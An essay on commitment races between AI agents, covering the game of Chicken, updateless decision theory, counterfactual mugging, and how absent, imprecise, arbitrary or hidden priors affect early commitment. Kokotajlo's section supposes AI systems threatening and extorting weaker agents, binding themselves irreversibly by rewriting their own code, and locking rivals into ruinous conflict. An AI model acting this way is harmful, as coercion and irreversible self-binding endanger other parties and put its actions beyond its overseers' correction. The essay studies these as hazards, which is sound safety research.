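# Indeterminate priors and commitment races between advanced AI agents

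## Commitment races, updateless agents and what an indeterminate prior is

A commitment race is a situation in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done. The agents can be people, firms, states or computer programs. A commitment is a binding restriction that an agent places on its own later behaviour and that others may be able to see or predict, such as a signed contract or code that a program can no longer change. Early commitments have more influence than late ones, so agents hurry and can bind themselves to incompatible actions.

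AI researchers have discussed the problem since at least 2009. Software may be able to bind itself far more firmly than a person can, and two AI systems bargaining over something large could lock each other into a conflict that neither can call off. The best-known version of the problem concerns "updateless" agents, which follow whichever plan looked best from their starting beliefs, or prior. Yet nobody has shown which prior a trained AI system has, or which it ought to have. If an agent has no settled prior, races might be less likely, because the agent has no settled reason to bind itself early. They might also be more dangerous, because its commitments would be arbitrary and hard to predict.

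### Chicken

Game theorists study the basic problem through a game called Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Each would most like to keep going while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. The payoffs below are for the driver who chooses the row, and they follow the numbers in *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023).

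| | Other driver swerves | Other driver keeps straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swerve | between −1 and 0 | −1 |
| Keep straight | 0 | −10 |

If the other driver goes straight, swerving is better because it loses 1 instead of 10. If the other driver swerves, going straight is better. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which each driver makes a definite choice. Each outcome favours a different driver, and the rules don't determine which one occurs.

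Suppose one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window, in full view of the other. The second driver is left with only the right-hand column, where the choice is between −1 and −10, and swerves. The first driver gets the best payoff in the game by having fewer options. This is an old point in the study of conflict. The University of California, San Diego lecture *Credible Commitments* lists reducing one's own freedom of action as a way to make a threat believable, along with changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk.

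Throwing out the wheel works only if the other driver knows about it and can still turn. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world after any nuclear attack, but the attack comes before the planned announcement, so the machine fails to deter it. A responsive rival is one that has not bound itself and will adapt to a commitment it sees or predicts. Throwing out the wheel wins against such a rival. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, each expecting the other to respond, they crash and each loses 10, whereas a driver who swerves loses at most 1.

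### Kokotajlo's argument

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this is a general hazard for a certain kind of agent and that advanced AI might be that kind. He described his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, though he later added that they had stood the test of time.

The argument starts from agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in the narrow sense that they give no weight to how a situation came about. If someone maliciously leaves such an agent with two bad options, it takes the less bad one and doesn't treat the malice as a reason to resist.

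An agent like this will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats, because once a threat has been made, resisting only leads to a worse outcome. Kokotajlo calls such agents "bullies" for the first habit and "cowards" for the second. In ordinary life, concern for reputation mostly hides this behavior. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect to have to hand it over again tomorrow, so even a pure consequentialist has reason to refuse. The argument therefore applies only where the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, that the immediate consequences outweigh the effects on reputation.

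Among such agents, whoever commits first controls the others. In Chicken, that is the driver who no longer has a steering wheel. In extortion, it can be the extortionist, or the victim if they are already bound not to pay when the threat arrives. When two agents divide a pie, the one who fixes a demand first gets most of it. Repeating the game does not remove the advantage. Kokotajlo points to the folk theorem, a result in game theory that says repeated play can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones.

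Every agent also has a reason to wait, since with more knowledge it would choose a better commitment. But if it waits, it may learn that another agent has already committed, and then have to submit. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing a growing pot of money or grabbing it. Both do well if they keep passing for a long time, but each gains by grabbing the pot one turn before the other would. In a commitment race, the agents' understanding grows instead of a pot of money, and they cut that growth short by committing early.

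Kokotajlo argues that an agent may bind itself while it is still ignorant of the considerations that would have warned it, because the pressure to commit acts from the beginning. This is his reply to the objection that an intelligent machine would see the collision coming and choose a wiser commitment. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because a toddler cannot bind herself to carry it out.

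A second objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, so machines might not either. Kokotajlo lists ways AI systems differ from people. An AI system could make a devastating commitment by altering its own code, and others might find that commitment easier to believe than a human promise. Some systems would be hard to retaliate against. Reputation might also restrain them less, for instance if they do not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. And people do sometimes fight ruinous fights, especially where no authority is above them. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify more thought than the problem has had, though he does not claim that disaster is the expected result, and these points do not show that it is. He hopes that any machine foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would be too foolish to hurt anyone, as has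 been suggested, but he would not count on it.

Which agent commits "first" depends on what each agent knows about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose Ann throws out her wheel at noon and Ben, who has heard nothing, throws out his at one. Ann's commitment did her no good, because Ben had not learned of it when he chose. Suppose instead that Ben works out at eleven that Ann is certain to throw out her wheel at noon. Her commitment then constrains him an hour before she makes it.

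Ben can gain such knowledge by thinking as well as by observing. For this reason, Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists as an unsolved problem of the field that commitment races extend into "logical time", the order in which agents reach conclusions by reasoning. An agent that thinks hard about a rival may discover what the rival will insist on, and if the agent is a coward in Kokotajlo's sense, it will then yield. It would have done better to commit before thinking about the rival.

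### Updateless choice

The surest way to win such a race is to have been committed all along. Updatelessness is a theory of choice that makes an agent act as if it had been. Decision theorists usually explain it with a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009).

A very reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. On tails, the predictor gives you $1,000, but only if you are someone who would have paid the $100 on heads. Before the toss, being a payer is worth

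½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450,

and being a refuser is worth nothing. Then the coin lands heads. You will never see the $1,000, and paying now simply loses $100.

An updateful agent chooses the act that is best given everything it now knows. It knows the coin came up heads, so it keeps its money. If someone had offered it a binding agreement to pay the day before, it would have signed, whether it followed causal or evidential decision theory, the two standard theories of rational choice. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best by its prior, even after learning facts that would favour another act, so it pays. It also knows the coin came up heads, but it does not let that change the weights with which it compares policies.

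Nesov's own version has a prize of $10,000, so before the coin is tossed, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. It also matters for commitment races that you hear about the deal only after the coin has landed, so you had no chance to sign a contract with a third party who would fine you for refusing. Only an agent with a standing disposition to act as it would have agreed to act can collect the prize.

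*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared, credits the theory to Wei Dai. The page defines the best agent as the one whose policy, a mapping from observations to actions, is best as estimated by its prior beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) put it more simply in *Embedded Agency*, saying that an agent should do whatever its earlier self would have committed to do.

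They also give an example without a supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. The rules reward Bob for stating his true belief. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing. But if Alice is the sort of player who shows low cards, Bob will infer that any hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice follows this better policy and hides a low card, even though she would lose nothing by showing it.

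Chicken can have the same structure. Macé and colleagues describe a version in which one player, the predictor, moves first but can foresee exactly how the other, again called Alice, will react. If Alice's policy is to swerve whenever the predictor keeps straight, the predictor keeps straight and she gets −1. If her policy is to keep straight whatever she sees, the predictor foresees a crash and swerves, and she gets 0. An updateful Alice cannot hold to the second policy, because once she sees the predictor keep straight, swerving is better for her, and the predictor knows she will think so. An updateless Alice would keep straight even then, so the predictor swerves. Its move depends on Alice's policy even though it moves first.

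### One resolution, many commitments

An agent can gain from updatelessness without anticipating the coin, the card game and the oncoming car one at a time. An unsigned essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, makes this clear by recasting the theory as a single general promise, which it calls "the great commitment", to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have bound yourself to do.

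This resolution covers many cases. A blackmailer who can predict your choices threatens to release an embarrassing secret unless you hand over $100, and making the threat costs the blackmailer a little. You refuse, because it would have been good to be bound to refuse, as the blackmailer would then have left you alone. In another case, a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if you are going to pay $1,000 on arrival, when nobody can force you to. You pay, because it would have been good to be bound to pay. You need not have thought of either case when you made the resolution, which is what Kokotajlo means when he describes going updateless as "like making a bunch of commitments all at once".

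Macé and colleagues note that in a commitment race, agents whose updatelessness is common knowledge have an advantage over updateful ones, which creates pressure to become updateless as soon as possible, perhaps before the agent has thought of everything that matters.

The resolution is also hard to escape, as the same essay illustrates with a variant of a case from the philosopher Will MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover your home in glitter, which will take some hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty if a predictor foresaw that you would take it, and otherwise contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. You see a bomb in the left-hand box. If you judged in advance that such a small risk of death was worth taking to avoid the cleaning, you still have to take that box. MacAskill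 considers this verdict a decisive objection to the theory, but the theory's defenders accept it. Evidence that the bet has gone wrong does not release the agent from it, and an updateless driver who has committed to going straight is in much the same position when she sees the other driver's steering wheel lying in the road.

Kokotajlo reports that when he first learned of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He says he is now glad that he could not bind himself to this.

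### Why every commitment depends on the prior

Working out "what it would have been good to commit to" requires probabilities. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a 2009 essay written soon after Nesov's, raises the question of where the two probabilities of one half in the coin case come from. In the story, they come from the predictor, who announces that the coin is fair. Outside such stories, an agent has to supply its own probabilities, and which commitments look good depends on the ones it uses.

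One of the comments under Nesov's essay shows how the recommendation can reverse. It adds a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* to pay the first. Let *p* be the probability, before you meet either, that the one you meet will be No-mega. With Nesov's sums, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better while *p* is below about one third, and refusing is better above that. Other commenters object that No-mega hardly matters once you have met the first predictor. That would settle the question for an updateful agent, but an updateless agent still has to weigh the two predictors by the probabilities it gave them at the start.

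The dependence is easier to take seriously in Chicken, because the doubt is about what kind of opponent Alice faces. Macé and colleagues add to their game a "crazy" predictor, who keeps straight whatever Alice's policy is. Let *p* now be Alice's prior probability that she faces this type. If she binds herself to keep straight, the normal predictor swerves and she gets 0, while the crazy one crashes into her and she gets −10, so her expected payoff is −10*p*. If her policy is to swerve when she sees the other car coming, both types keep straight and she gets −1 for certain. Binding herself is the better policy exactly when *p* is below 1/10. This threshold is the loss from yielding divided by the loss from a crash, so if a crash gave her −1,000 instead of −10, she should bind herself only when *p* is below 1/1,000.

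The same arithmetic can lead two careful drivers to crash. Suppose each puts the chance of an unresponsive rival at 5 per cent. Each calculates an expected loss of 0.5 from committing and a certain loss of 1 from yielding, so both commit and both lose 10. If one of them had started from 20 per cent, that driver would have stayed responsive, and the pair would have lost 1 between them. Neither driver miscalculated. The outcome depended on the probabilities they started with, and Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should choose those. They mention, as an admittedly unrealistic option, the principle of indifference, which spreads probability evenly over the possibilities one has thought of. Under that principle, Alice would give the crazy type a probability of one half and swerve. If she instead considered how such opponents come to exist, and concluded that unresponsive ones rarely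 survive, she might start from one in fifty and commit.

### Why a trained network has no prior to look up

Some theoretical agents have exact prior probabilities by definition. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, each described by a program *q*, and gives that program the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. In principle, one could use this prior to calculate what AIXI would have committed to at the outset, but nobody can do so in practice because AIXI is uncomputable.

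Demski and Garrabrant explain why no real agent is like this. Unlike AIXI, which is outside its world and larger than it, a real agent is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than it, so it cannot hold even one fully accurate hypothesis about the whole world, let alone all of them. It will keep thinking of new possibilities. Updateless choice makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, which a realistic earlier self could not do. Macé and colleagues respond with open-minded updatelessness, in which the agent revises its prior when it thinks of new possibilities.

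A neural network is even further from AIXI. It is a learned agent, meaning that its behaviour comes from training rather than from a written decision rule and prior. Engineers start with random numerical weights and adjust them over a vast number of examples until the outputs score well. The trained network may act as if it had expectations about an opponent, but it contains no explicit list of hypotheses and their probabilities. A language model does compute probabilities for the next piece of text, but deriving from them the probability that a bargaining partner will back down requires assumptions that the training did not supply.

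It is also unclear which moment would count as the start. Before training, the weights are random and encode no beliefs about opponents. After training, the network has learned a great deal about how people and machines bargain, very possibly from texts that include essays on commitment races. One could also pick the moment just before a particular negotiation begins. These starting points could give different priors and, given the payoffs in Chicken, different commitments. A learned agent can still behave like an updateless one in some situations, since training may leave it with a fixed habit of refusing threats. But that habit would come from whatever training rewarded, and may never have been evaluated against a prior.

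### Four meanings of an indeterminate prior

"Indeterminate" can describe several different conditions, and arguments about commitment races often slide between them. Prior indeterminacy is the umbrella term for four.

An *absent* prior means that nothing in the agent fixes one set of starting probabilities. For example, if a man gave no odds a year ago on his neighbours moving house, any figure he now reports for those odds is one he has made up today. An updateless agent with an absent prior cannot carry out its instruction to follow the plan that is best by its prior, because it has no prior to judge plans by.

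An *imprecise* prior is a set of probability functions, none of which is favoured over the others. Suppose a householder asks two builders whether her roof will fail this winter. One puts the chance at 5 per cent and the other at 30, and she has no reason to trust either more. She would still reject an estimate of 90 per cent, but her opinion covers a range rather than a single number. If Alice's opinion about crazy predictors had the same range, it would include values on both sides of the 10 per cent threshold. She should bind herself if the chance is 5 per cent but not if it is 30, so she would need a further rule to decide.

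An agent with an *arbitrary* prior does have definite probabilities, but reason does not single them out and other agents have different ones. For example, two sisters playing poker with a stranger might assume different bluffing rates, one half and one in ten, and no amount of reasoning before the first hand would show which is right. Some theorists think all priors are like this. In the discussion under Dai's essay, Dai says it would be "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice of prior were subjective or arbitrary. One commenter answers that it is subjective, and that there is no uniquely correct prior, just as there is no uniquely correct programming language in which to measure the length of AIXI's programs. On this view, agents do well in the worlds to which their prior gives weight, and no prior is best in all worlds.

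A *hidden* prior is also definite, but the agent's rivals cannot learn it. For example, a woman selling her house has privately settled on an 80 per cent chance that a second buyer will turn up. She knows exactly how long she will hold out, but the buyer she is negotiating with has no way to find out.

These conditions can overlap. The sisters' assumptions about bluffing are arbitrary, and at the poker table they are hidden too. The conditions can also be hard to tell apart from outside. A rival who looks for an agent's prior will fail to find a number whether the prior is absent or hidden, but only an agent with a hidden prior has a settled number to act on.

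The distinction matters for commitment races. An agent whose prior is absent or imprecise may be unable to tell whether binding itself would benefit it, which suggests that it will hesitate. An agent whose prior is arbitrary or hidden can tell, and can act at once, but a rival that has a different prior or cannot discover the agent's will fail to allow for the commitment, which suggests that the two will clash. So people who disagree about whether prior indeterminacy eases or worsens these races may partly be disagreeing about which of the four conditions real AI systems are in.

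## Theoretical arguments that an unsettled prior prevents early commitment

Several writers have given reasons to expect that an agent without a settled prior will avoid committing early, though some did so while discussing other questions. The reasons apply to different kinds of agents, and none of them rules out all early commitments.

### A prior that gives no clear recommendation

The simplest argument uses the Chicken game of Macé and colleagues, in which Alice should bind herself to keep straight only if *p*, her prior probability of facing a crazy predictor, is below 1/10. Suppose her prior is imprecise, with *p* ranging from 0.02 to 0.30. Binding herself is then worth −0.2 at the low end and −3 at the high end, while yielding is worth −1, so binding is better at the low end and yielding is better at the high end.

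Alice needs a further rule, and Jake Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* describes several that decision theorists have proposed. Maximality permits an act unless some single alternative does better under every probability function in the set. Binding does better at a probability of 0.02 and yielding at 0.30, so maximality permits both. Worst-case choice, or Γ-maximin, ranks acts by their lowest expected value, which is −3 for binding and −1 for yielding, so Alice yields. Best-case choice ranks acts by their highest expected value, which is −0.2 for binding and −1 for yielding, so she binds herself.

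Minimax regret, which is not on Chandler's list, selects the act whose largest possible shortfall against the alternative is smallest. If Alice binds herself and 0.30 was the right figure, she does worse by 2 than if she had yielded. If she yields and 0.02 was the right figure, she does worse by 0.8 than if she had bound herself. Under this rule, she therefore yields.

Now suppose a crash has a payoff of −2 instead of −10. Binding herself is then worth between −0.04 and −0.6, which is better than −1 under every prior in the set, so she should bind herself under every rule.

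| Rule | Crash costs 10 | Crash costs 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximality | Permits both | Bind |
| Worst-case choice | Yield | Bind |
| Minimax regret | Yield | Bind |
| Best-case choice | Bind | Bind |

So an imprecise prior can restrain Alice only when her range straddles the threshold, which falls as crashes get worse. With a range of 0.02 to 0.30, this happens when a crash is between about 3.3 and 50 times as bad as yielding. Below that, she binds herself despite her uncertainty. Above it, yielding is better under every prior in the set, so a precise agent with any one of them would also have held back. Even when the range straddles the threshold, Alice may still bind herself. If the range ran only from 0.02 to 0.15, and a crash were a loss of 10 and yielding a loss of 1, she would bind herself under minimax regret because yielding has the larger maximum regret (0.8 against 0.5).

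A wider range for *p* straddles the threshold in more games. One way to model an absent prior is to let *p* take any value from 0 to 1, and that range straddles the threshold in every game of Chicken, because a crash is always worse than yielding. The argument is therefore strongest for agents with no prior at all, provided they choose by the worst case. Under maximality, both waiting and committing are always permissible for these agents.

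That permission restrains an agent only weakly. Anthony DiGiovanni defends maximality in *Should you go with your best guess?* and suggests that when it permits several acts, an agent can choose between them on other grounds, such as moral constraints. An AI system trained to avoid threats might therefore hold back from committing, but if one trained to bargain hard chose to commit, its imprecise prior would not stop it.

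Small changes in incentives or evidence often fail to settle what an agent with imprecise beliefs should think or do. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening, and it gives the argument more support. DiGiovanni gives the example of someone with no idea whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe more or less likely, who then learns that an open letter in favour of a pause has gone from nearly 34,000 signatures to 40,000. The news is some evidence, but not enough for them to form an opinion. Similarly, if Alice stood to gain an extra 0.5 from binding herself, her threshold would rise from 0.10 to 0.15, still well inside her range. A precise agent at 0.12 would switch from yielding to binding. Small increases in the prize should therefore prompt fewer commitments among imprecise agents than among precise ones, though small penalties will also deter fewer.

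### No duty to a standpoint the agent never held

Updateless agents are a harder case, because they count as committed before any race begins. Their commitments depend on the claim that an agent should still follow a plan later on because it was best by the prior. DiGiovanni rejects this claim in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). The essay is mainly about anthropics (what you can infer from your own existence and place in the world), but the argument applies more widely. If an agent still has a decision to make, then it has not bound itself, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for it to decide as though it still had only its prior. In counterfactual mugging, the world in which the coin landed the other way had equal weight before the toss, but it doesn't exist now. On this view, an agent should commit to paying if it can do so beforehand, but should keep its money if it is "born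 into" the problem.

DiGiovanni illustrates the difference with a betting problem adapted from Briggs. On Sunday, scientists toss a fair coin and offer Beauty a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, with a little added in her favour. They then put her to sleep and wake her once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails. She cannot tell the wakings apart. At each waking they offer her a second bet, which loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails, again with a little added in her favour. On one common view, Beauty should on waking give tails a probability of two thirds, because tails produces twice as many wakings. She also knows that she will choose the same way at both wakings, so accepting would bring her $10 in all on tails, and the second bet looks slightly favourable. But if she takes every bet, she loses about $5 however the coin landed.

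Beauty can foresee this on Sunday. If she can bind herself then, she should commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, DiGiovanni finds no mistake in her taking the second bet when she wakes, because she is using her current beliefs to choose among the acts still open to her.

A trained network resembles an agent born into its problems, since it never evaluated the possible worlds using only a prior. If DiGiovanni is right, such a system has no reason to work out what it would have promised and then keep that promise, though training may still have given it a habit of doing so. DiGiovanni also grants that treating optimality by some prior as a basic principle is not a provable error.

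The case of Beauty on Sunday shows the main limit of the argument, which is that an agent may still bind itself based on its current beliefs. If Alice currently gives the crazy type a probability of 5 per cent, she does better to throw out her steering wheel before the other driver settles on a policy, and she doesn't need an earlier prior to conclude this. DiGiovanni's argument removes only the commitments that an agent would have inherited. The agents in Kokotajlo's original race have no inherited commitments and therefore hurry to make new ones.

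### Commitments that the agent may revise

An agent using open-minded updatelessness still acts on its prior, but can revise that prior when it thinks of a new possibility. Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor might be crazy. She plans to keep straight whatever happens and expects the other driver to swerve. When she sees the other car keep coming, the possibility occurs to her. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she would have given the crazy type at the outset, had she thought of it, and follows the policy that would have been best by that revised prior. She does not condition on having seen the car keep straight, because that would be ordinary updating.

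Macé and colleagues define two versions of the idea. In the ex-ante-optimal version, Alice adopts whatever policy the revised prior favours. If that prior gives the crazy type a probability of 0.30, she swerves, since swerving is worth −1 and keeping straight is worth −3. But a normal predictor can foresee this and will keep straight to make her consider the crazy type. She will then lose 1 to a rival who would have swerved for a more stubborn driver.

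In the unexploitable version, Alice revises her policy except where doing so would let an adversary profit, and in those cases she sticks to her original plan. She then loses nothing to the normal predictor, but she crashes into every crazy one, and this policy is worth −3 under her revised prior.

Alice cannot have both properties here, because she cannot tell the two types apart when she sees a car keep straight, so she must respond to both in the same way. If she swerves, the normal type exploits her, and if she doesn't, she is following a policy that she now thinks was a mistake. The conflict disappears when the revised probability is below 1/10, since keeping straight then gives her both properties. Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante-optimal version and accept that it is sometimes exploitable.

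This version makes hasty commitments less harmful, because the agent can drop a commitment that it made before it had thought of something important. It also makes them less useful, because a rival that knows how to make the agent reconsider can get around them. Both effects ought to weaken the race. But Macé and colleagues list conditions under which an open-minded agent might want to give up its open-mindedness permanently. One is that other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. If so, the agent again has a reason to hurry, so that it can give up its open-mindedness before its rivals do.

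Kokotajlo has objected that rivals can manipulate what an agent becomes aware of. If a rival behaves crazily in a way the agent never imagined, the agent will add that possibility to its prior, perhaps with substantial weight, and may conclude that it should have planned to give in. Agents would then race to commit to strange strategies in order to shape one another's revised priors, which recreates the original commitment race problem. Defenders of open-mindedness reply that the agent would have planned to give in anyway if it had thought of such behavior from the start, so a rival can profit only by showing it something it would have wanted to know.

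The reply works if Alice arrives at the right revised prior, but the theory gives her little help in finding it. Macé and colleagues discuss reverse Bayesianism, a popular principle under which the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities when you think of a new one. The principle doesn't determine how probable the new possibility should be. In Chicken, Alice's best choice depends on whether that probability is above or below 1/10, and a rival who convincingly feigns madness is trying to change it.

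In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski proposes that agents go further and learn which prior they endorse. Suppose engineers want to build an updateless AI around the human prior and have narrowed the candidates to two. They can't tell which is correct, but the AI will be able to. If it stays updateless about this question, it will keep giving weight to the wrong candidate even after it learns the answer, which could be catastrophic by the standards of the right one. The engineers would clearly want it to learn. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors, and that they are unsure which beliefs they ought to endorse.

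The essay does not settle how long an agent should hold to its old prior, but it includes a toy calculation. The predictor from counterfactual mugging returns five times, each time asking for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An ordinary updateless agent pays every time. Demski instead has the agent's two possible selves, the one who pays and the one who benefits, bargain over the policy. Each starts with $500, each payment brings the other self $10,000, and the bargain maximises the product of their final sums. Two payments leave them with $300 and $20,500, a product of 6.15 million. Three payments give $200 times $30,500, or 6.1 million, and five give zero because the payer has nothing left. The agent therefore stops after two payments. A bargaining AI built this way would honour an early commitment for a time and then let it lapse, so it would gain less from committing early,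 and the commitment would do less damage.

Martín Soto, whose conversations with Demski helped shape the essay, objects in its comments that no update is known in advance to be safe, because other agents can punish an agent for learning which prior it endorses, as for learning anything else. Demski is willing to assume that such punishment doesn't happen in order to get clean results, as long as the theory behaves tolerably when the assumption fails. He also hopes to keep some of the benefits of updatelessness by having the agent accept the predictor's offer only some of the time. Soto replies that this spreads the trade-off over several decisions without removing it, since in each one the agent either uses the new information or doesn't.

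Soto's point rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that partial revision does worse than either extreme in the situations AI systems are likely to face. Nobody has worked out what would work best in those situations.

### Selection against agents that bet everything on a prior

In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto gives another reason to doubt that fully updateless agents will be common. They will probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they stay stuck with poor priors and because agents with different priors fail to coordinate. If so, training, competition and developers' choices should tend to eliminate them.

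This can happen to an agent whose bets are all good by its own standards. Suppose a reckless gambler wins an even-money bet 60 per cent of the time and stakes everything each round. Expected wealth grows by a fifth with every bet, so after ten rounds it is about six times the starting amount. But the chance of winning all ten bets is only 0.6 per cent, and a gambler who loses any of them has nothing, so few of the survivors would be such gamblers. An updateless agent takes similar risks when it accepts ruin in the worlds to which its prior gave little weight.

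Soto also makes the main counterargument, which is that updateful agents can respond well to what they learn, but others may exploit the way their acts depend on new information. In Chicken, a driver who always swerves when the other car won't loses to anyone who commits to driving straight. Soto argues that no rule can tell an agent, independently of its beliefs, when to let information affect its acts. Whether selection favours commitment therefore depends on the population. It does where unresponsive rivals are rare, because a driver who won't respond does better there.

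Economic theory also suggests that selection can produce agents who stick to their plans. *Evolution and Ambiguity* (2021) models the preferences that evolution would favour when the odds are unknown, and finds that they are dynamically consistent, meaning the agent later carries out the plan it would have chosen beforehand. Such agents violate consequentialism in the economic sense, the principle that only outcomes which are still possible should affect a choice, just as an updateless agent does when it pays the predictor. So the gambler's fate is a reason to expect selection against large, irreversible bets on a prior, but much less reason to expect it against small, regular ones, such as a settled habit of refusing to be bullied.

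### Waiting is also a choice

Holding back has a downside in Chicken, though all these arguments treat it as the safe default. If Alice does not bind herself, the normal predictor keeps straight and she loses 1. An agent that takes a long time to decide whether to commit has chosen to stay responsive in the meantime.

How much Alice loses this way depends on what her rivals expect. Suppose the other driver faces the same payoffs and thinks Alice will stand firm with probability *q*. By the same arithmetic, that driver challenges her whenever *q* is below 1/10. If everyone knows that Alice chooses by the worst case and has a wide range of priors, then *q* is close to zero and everyone challenges her. One commenter on Soto's essay goes further and argues that if opponents foresee that you will yield to someone who always keeps straight, they have reason to become that kind of driver. So when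 some agents hold back, the rest gain more by committing.

An agent that follows maximality is harder to predict, because the rule permits either act. If its rivals think there is even a 15 per cent chance that it will stand firm, challenging it is not worth the risk. Its indeterminacy then protects it, but only because it sometimes commits.

*Decision making under indeterminacy* (Williams, 2013) is about what such an agent does when it has to act. Williams imagines a selfish man, Alpha, who is about to enter a machine. Someone called Omega will come out, and there is no fact of the matter about whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can invest about $100 now to make Omega thousands of dollars richer. Investing is the better choice if they are the same person and the worse one if they are not. Williams defends an inconstant pattern of behaviour, in which Alpha would sometimes invest and sometimes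 refuse if he faced the same offer many times. On one interpretation, which Williams calls mind-making, an agent that has to act really forms a judgement, on an arbitrary basis.

If AI systems behave like this, an imprecise prior offers only temporary protection. The first time Alice has to decide about an oncoming car, she makes up her mind that *p* is, say, below 1/10, and from then on acts like an agent with a definite but arbitrary prior. Two such agents could make up their minds in incompatible ways.

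### Elga's case against imprecise beliefs

A more basic challenge is that imprecise beliefs may be irrational, in which case a well-designed agent would not have them. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues for this with two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You will be offered A and then, immediately afterwards, B. You know all this in advance, and your opinion about H will not change between the offers. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so Elga holds that no rational agent would refuse both.

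An agent with a precise probability for H never refuses both bets. It accepts Bet A if its probability is below 60 per cent and Bet B if its probability is above 40 per cent, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But if an agent's probability for H runs from 10 to 80 per cent, maximality permits it to refuse A and then B, and so miss the $5 it would have gained by taking both.

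One repair Elga considers is to bet by the midpoint of your range, here 45 per cent, but then you would act exactly as if you had a precise probability, and the imprecision would serve no purpose. Another is to refuse A while planning to accept B. Elga replies that if you care only about money, breaking the plan costs you nothing, and the plan gives you no reason to accept B when the time comes. DiGiovanni's argument against obeying an earlier standpoint relies on much the same idea.

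Chandler answers that Elga's principle is stronger than Elga has justified, and offers a weaker one. It requires an agent to take at least one bet if the agent is also sure that it will choose rationally later, that its opinion about H will stay the same, and that it will remember what it did. Worst-case choice satisfies this principle, but maximality does not. Suppose a worst-case agent's probability for H ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B, because B alone could have an expected value as low as −$7.50. If it has accepted A, it will also accept B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while A alone could have an expected value as low as −$5. Looking ahead from the start, the agent sees that accepting A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so it accepts A.

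The dispute affects commitment races because, even if Elga is right that ideal agents have precise priors, two such agents might have different ones. Elga points out that requiring precise priors does not make any one prior correct, so the argument would replace imprecise priors with arbitrary ones.

Commitment also solves Elga's problem. If an agent could bind itself in advance to a policy for both offers, maximality would rule out refusing both, because that is $5 worse than accepting both under every probability in the agent's range. Chandler observes that Elga's agent never gets to make that choice. If an agent could make it, its imprecise prior would give it a reason to bind itself early, since a precise agent collects its gains without binding itself.

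### Paying to stay ignorant

The worst-case rule restrained Alice in the original game and passes Chandler's test, but an agent that follows it can expect to lose by receiving free information before a decision. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with precise beliefs never expects this. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that his result does not carry over to imprecise beliefs.

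In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. Someone picks an urn by tossing a fair coin and draws a marble from it. You may bet on black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. Before you know which urn was picked, the probability of black is exactly one half, and the bet is worth 1. Once you know, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn might hold no black marbles or only black ones. Your opinion has become less precise because you learned something, an effect known as dilation. A worst-case agent would now refuse the bet, since its expected value might be −1. Foreseeing this, the agent would pay up to 1 not to be told which urn was picked.

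Bradley and Steele prove that maximality sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid free information but never requires it. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs can do better, and they regard this as a reason to prefer maximality.

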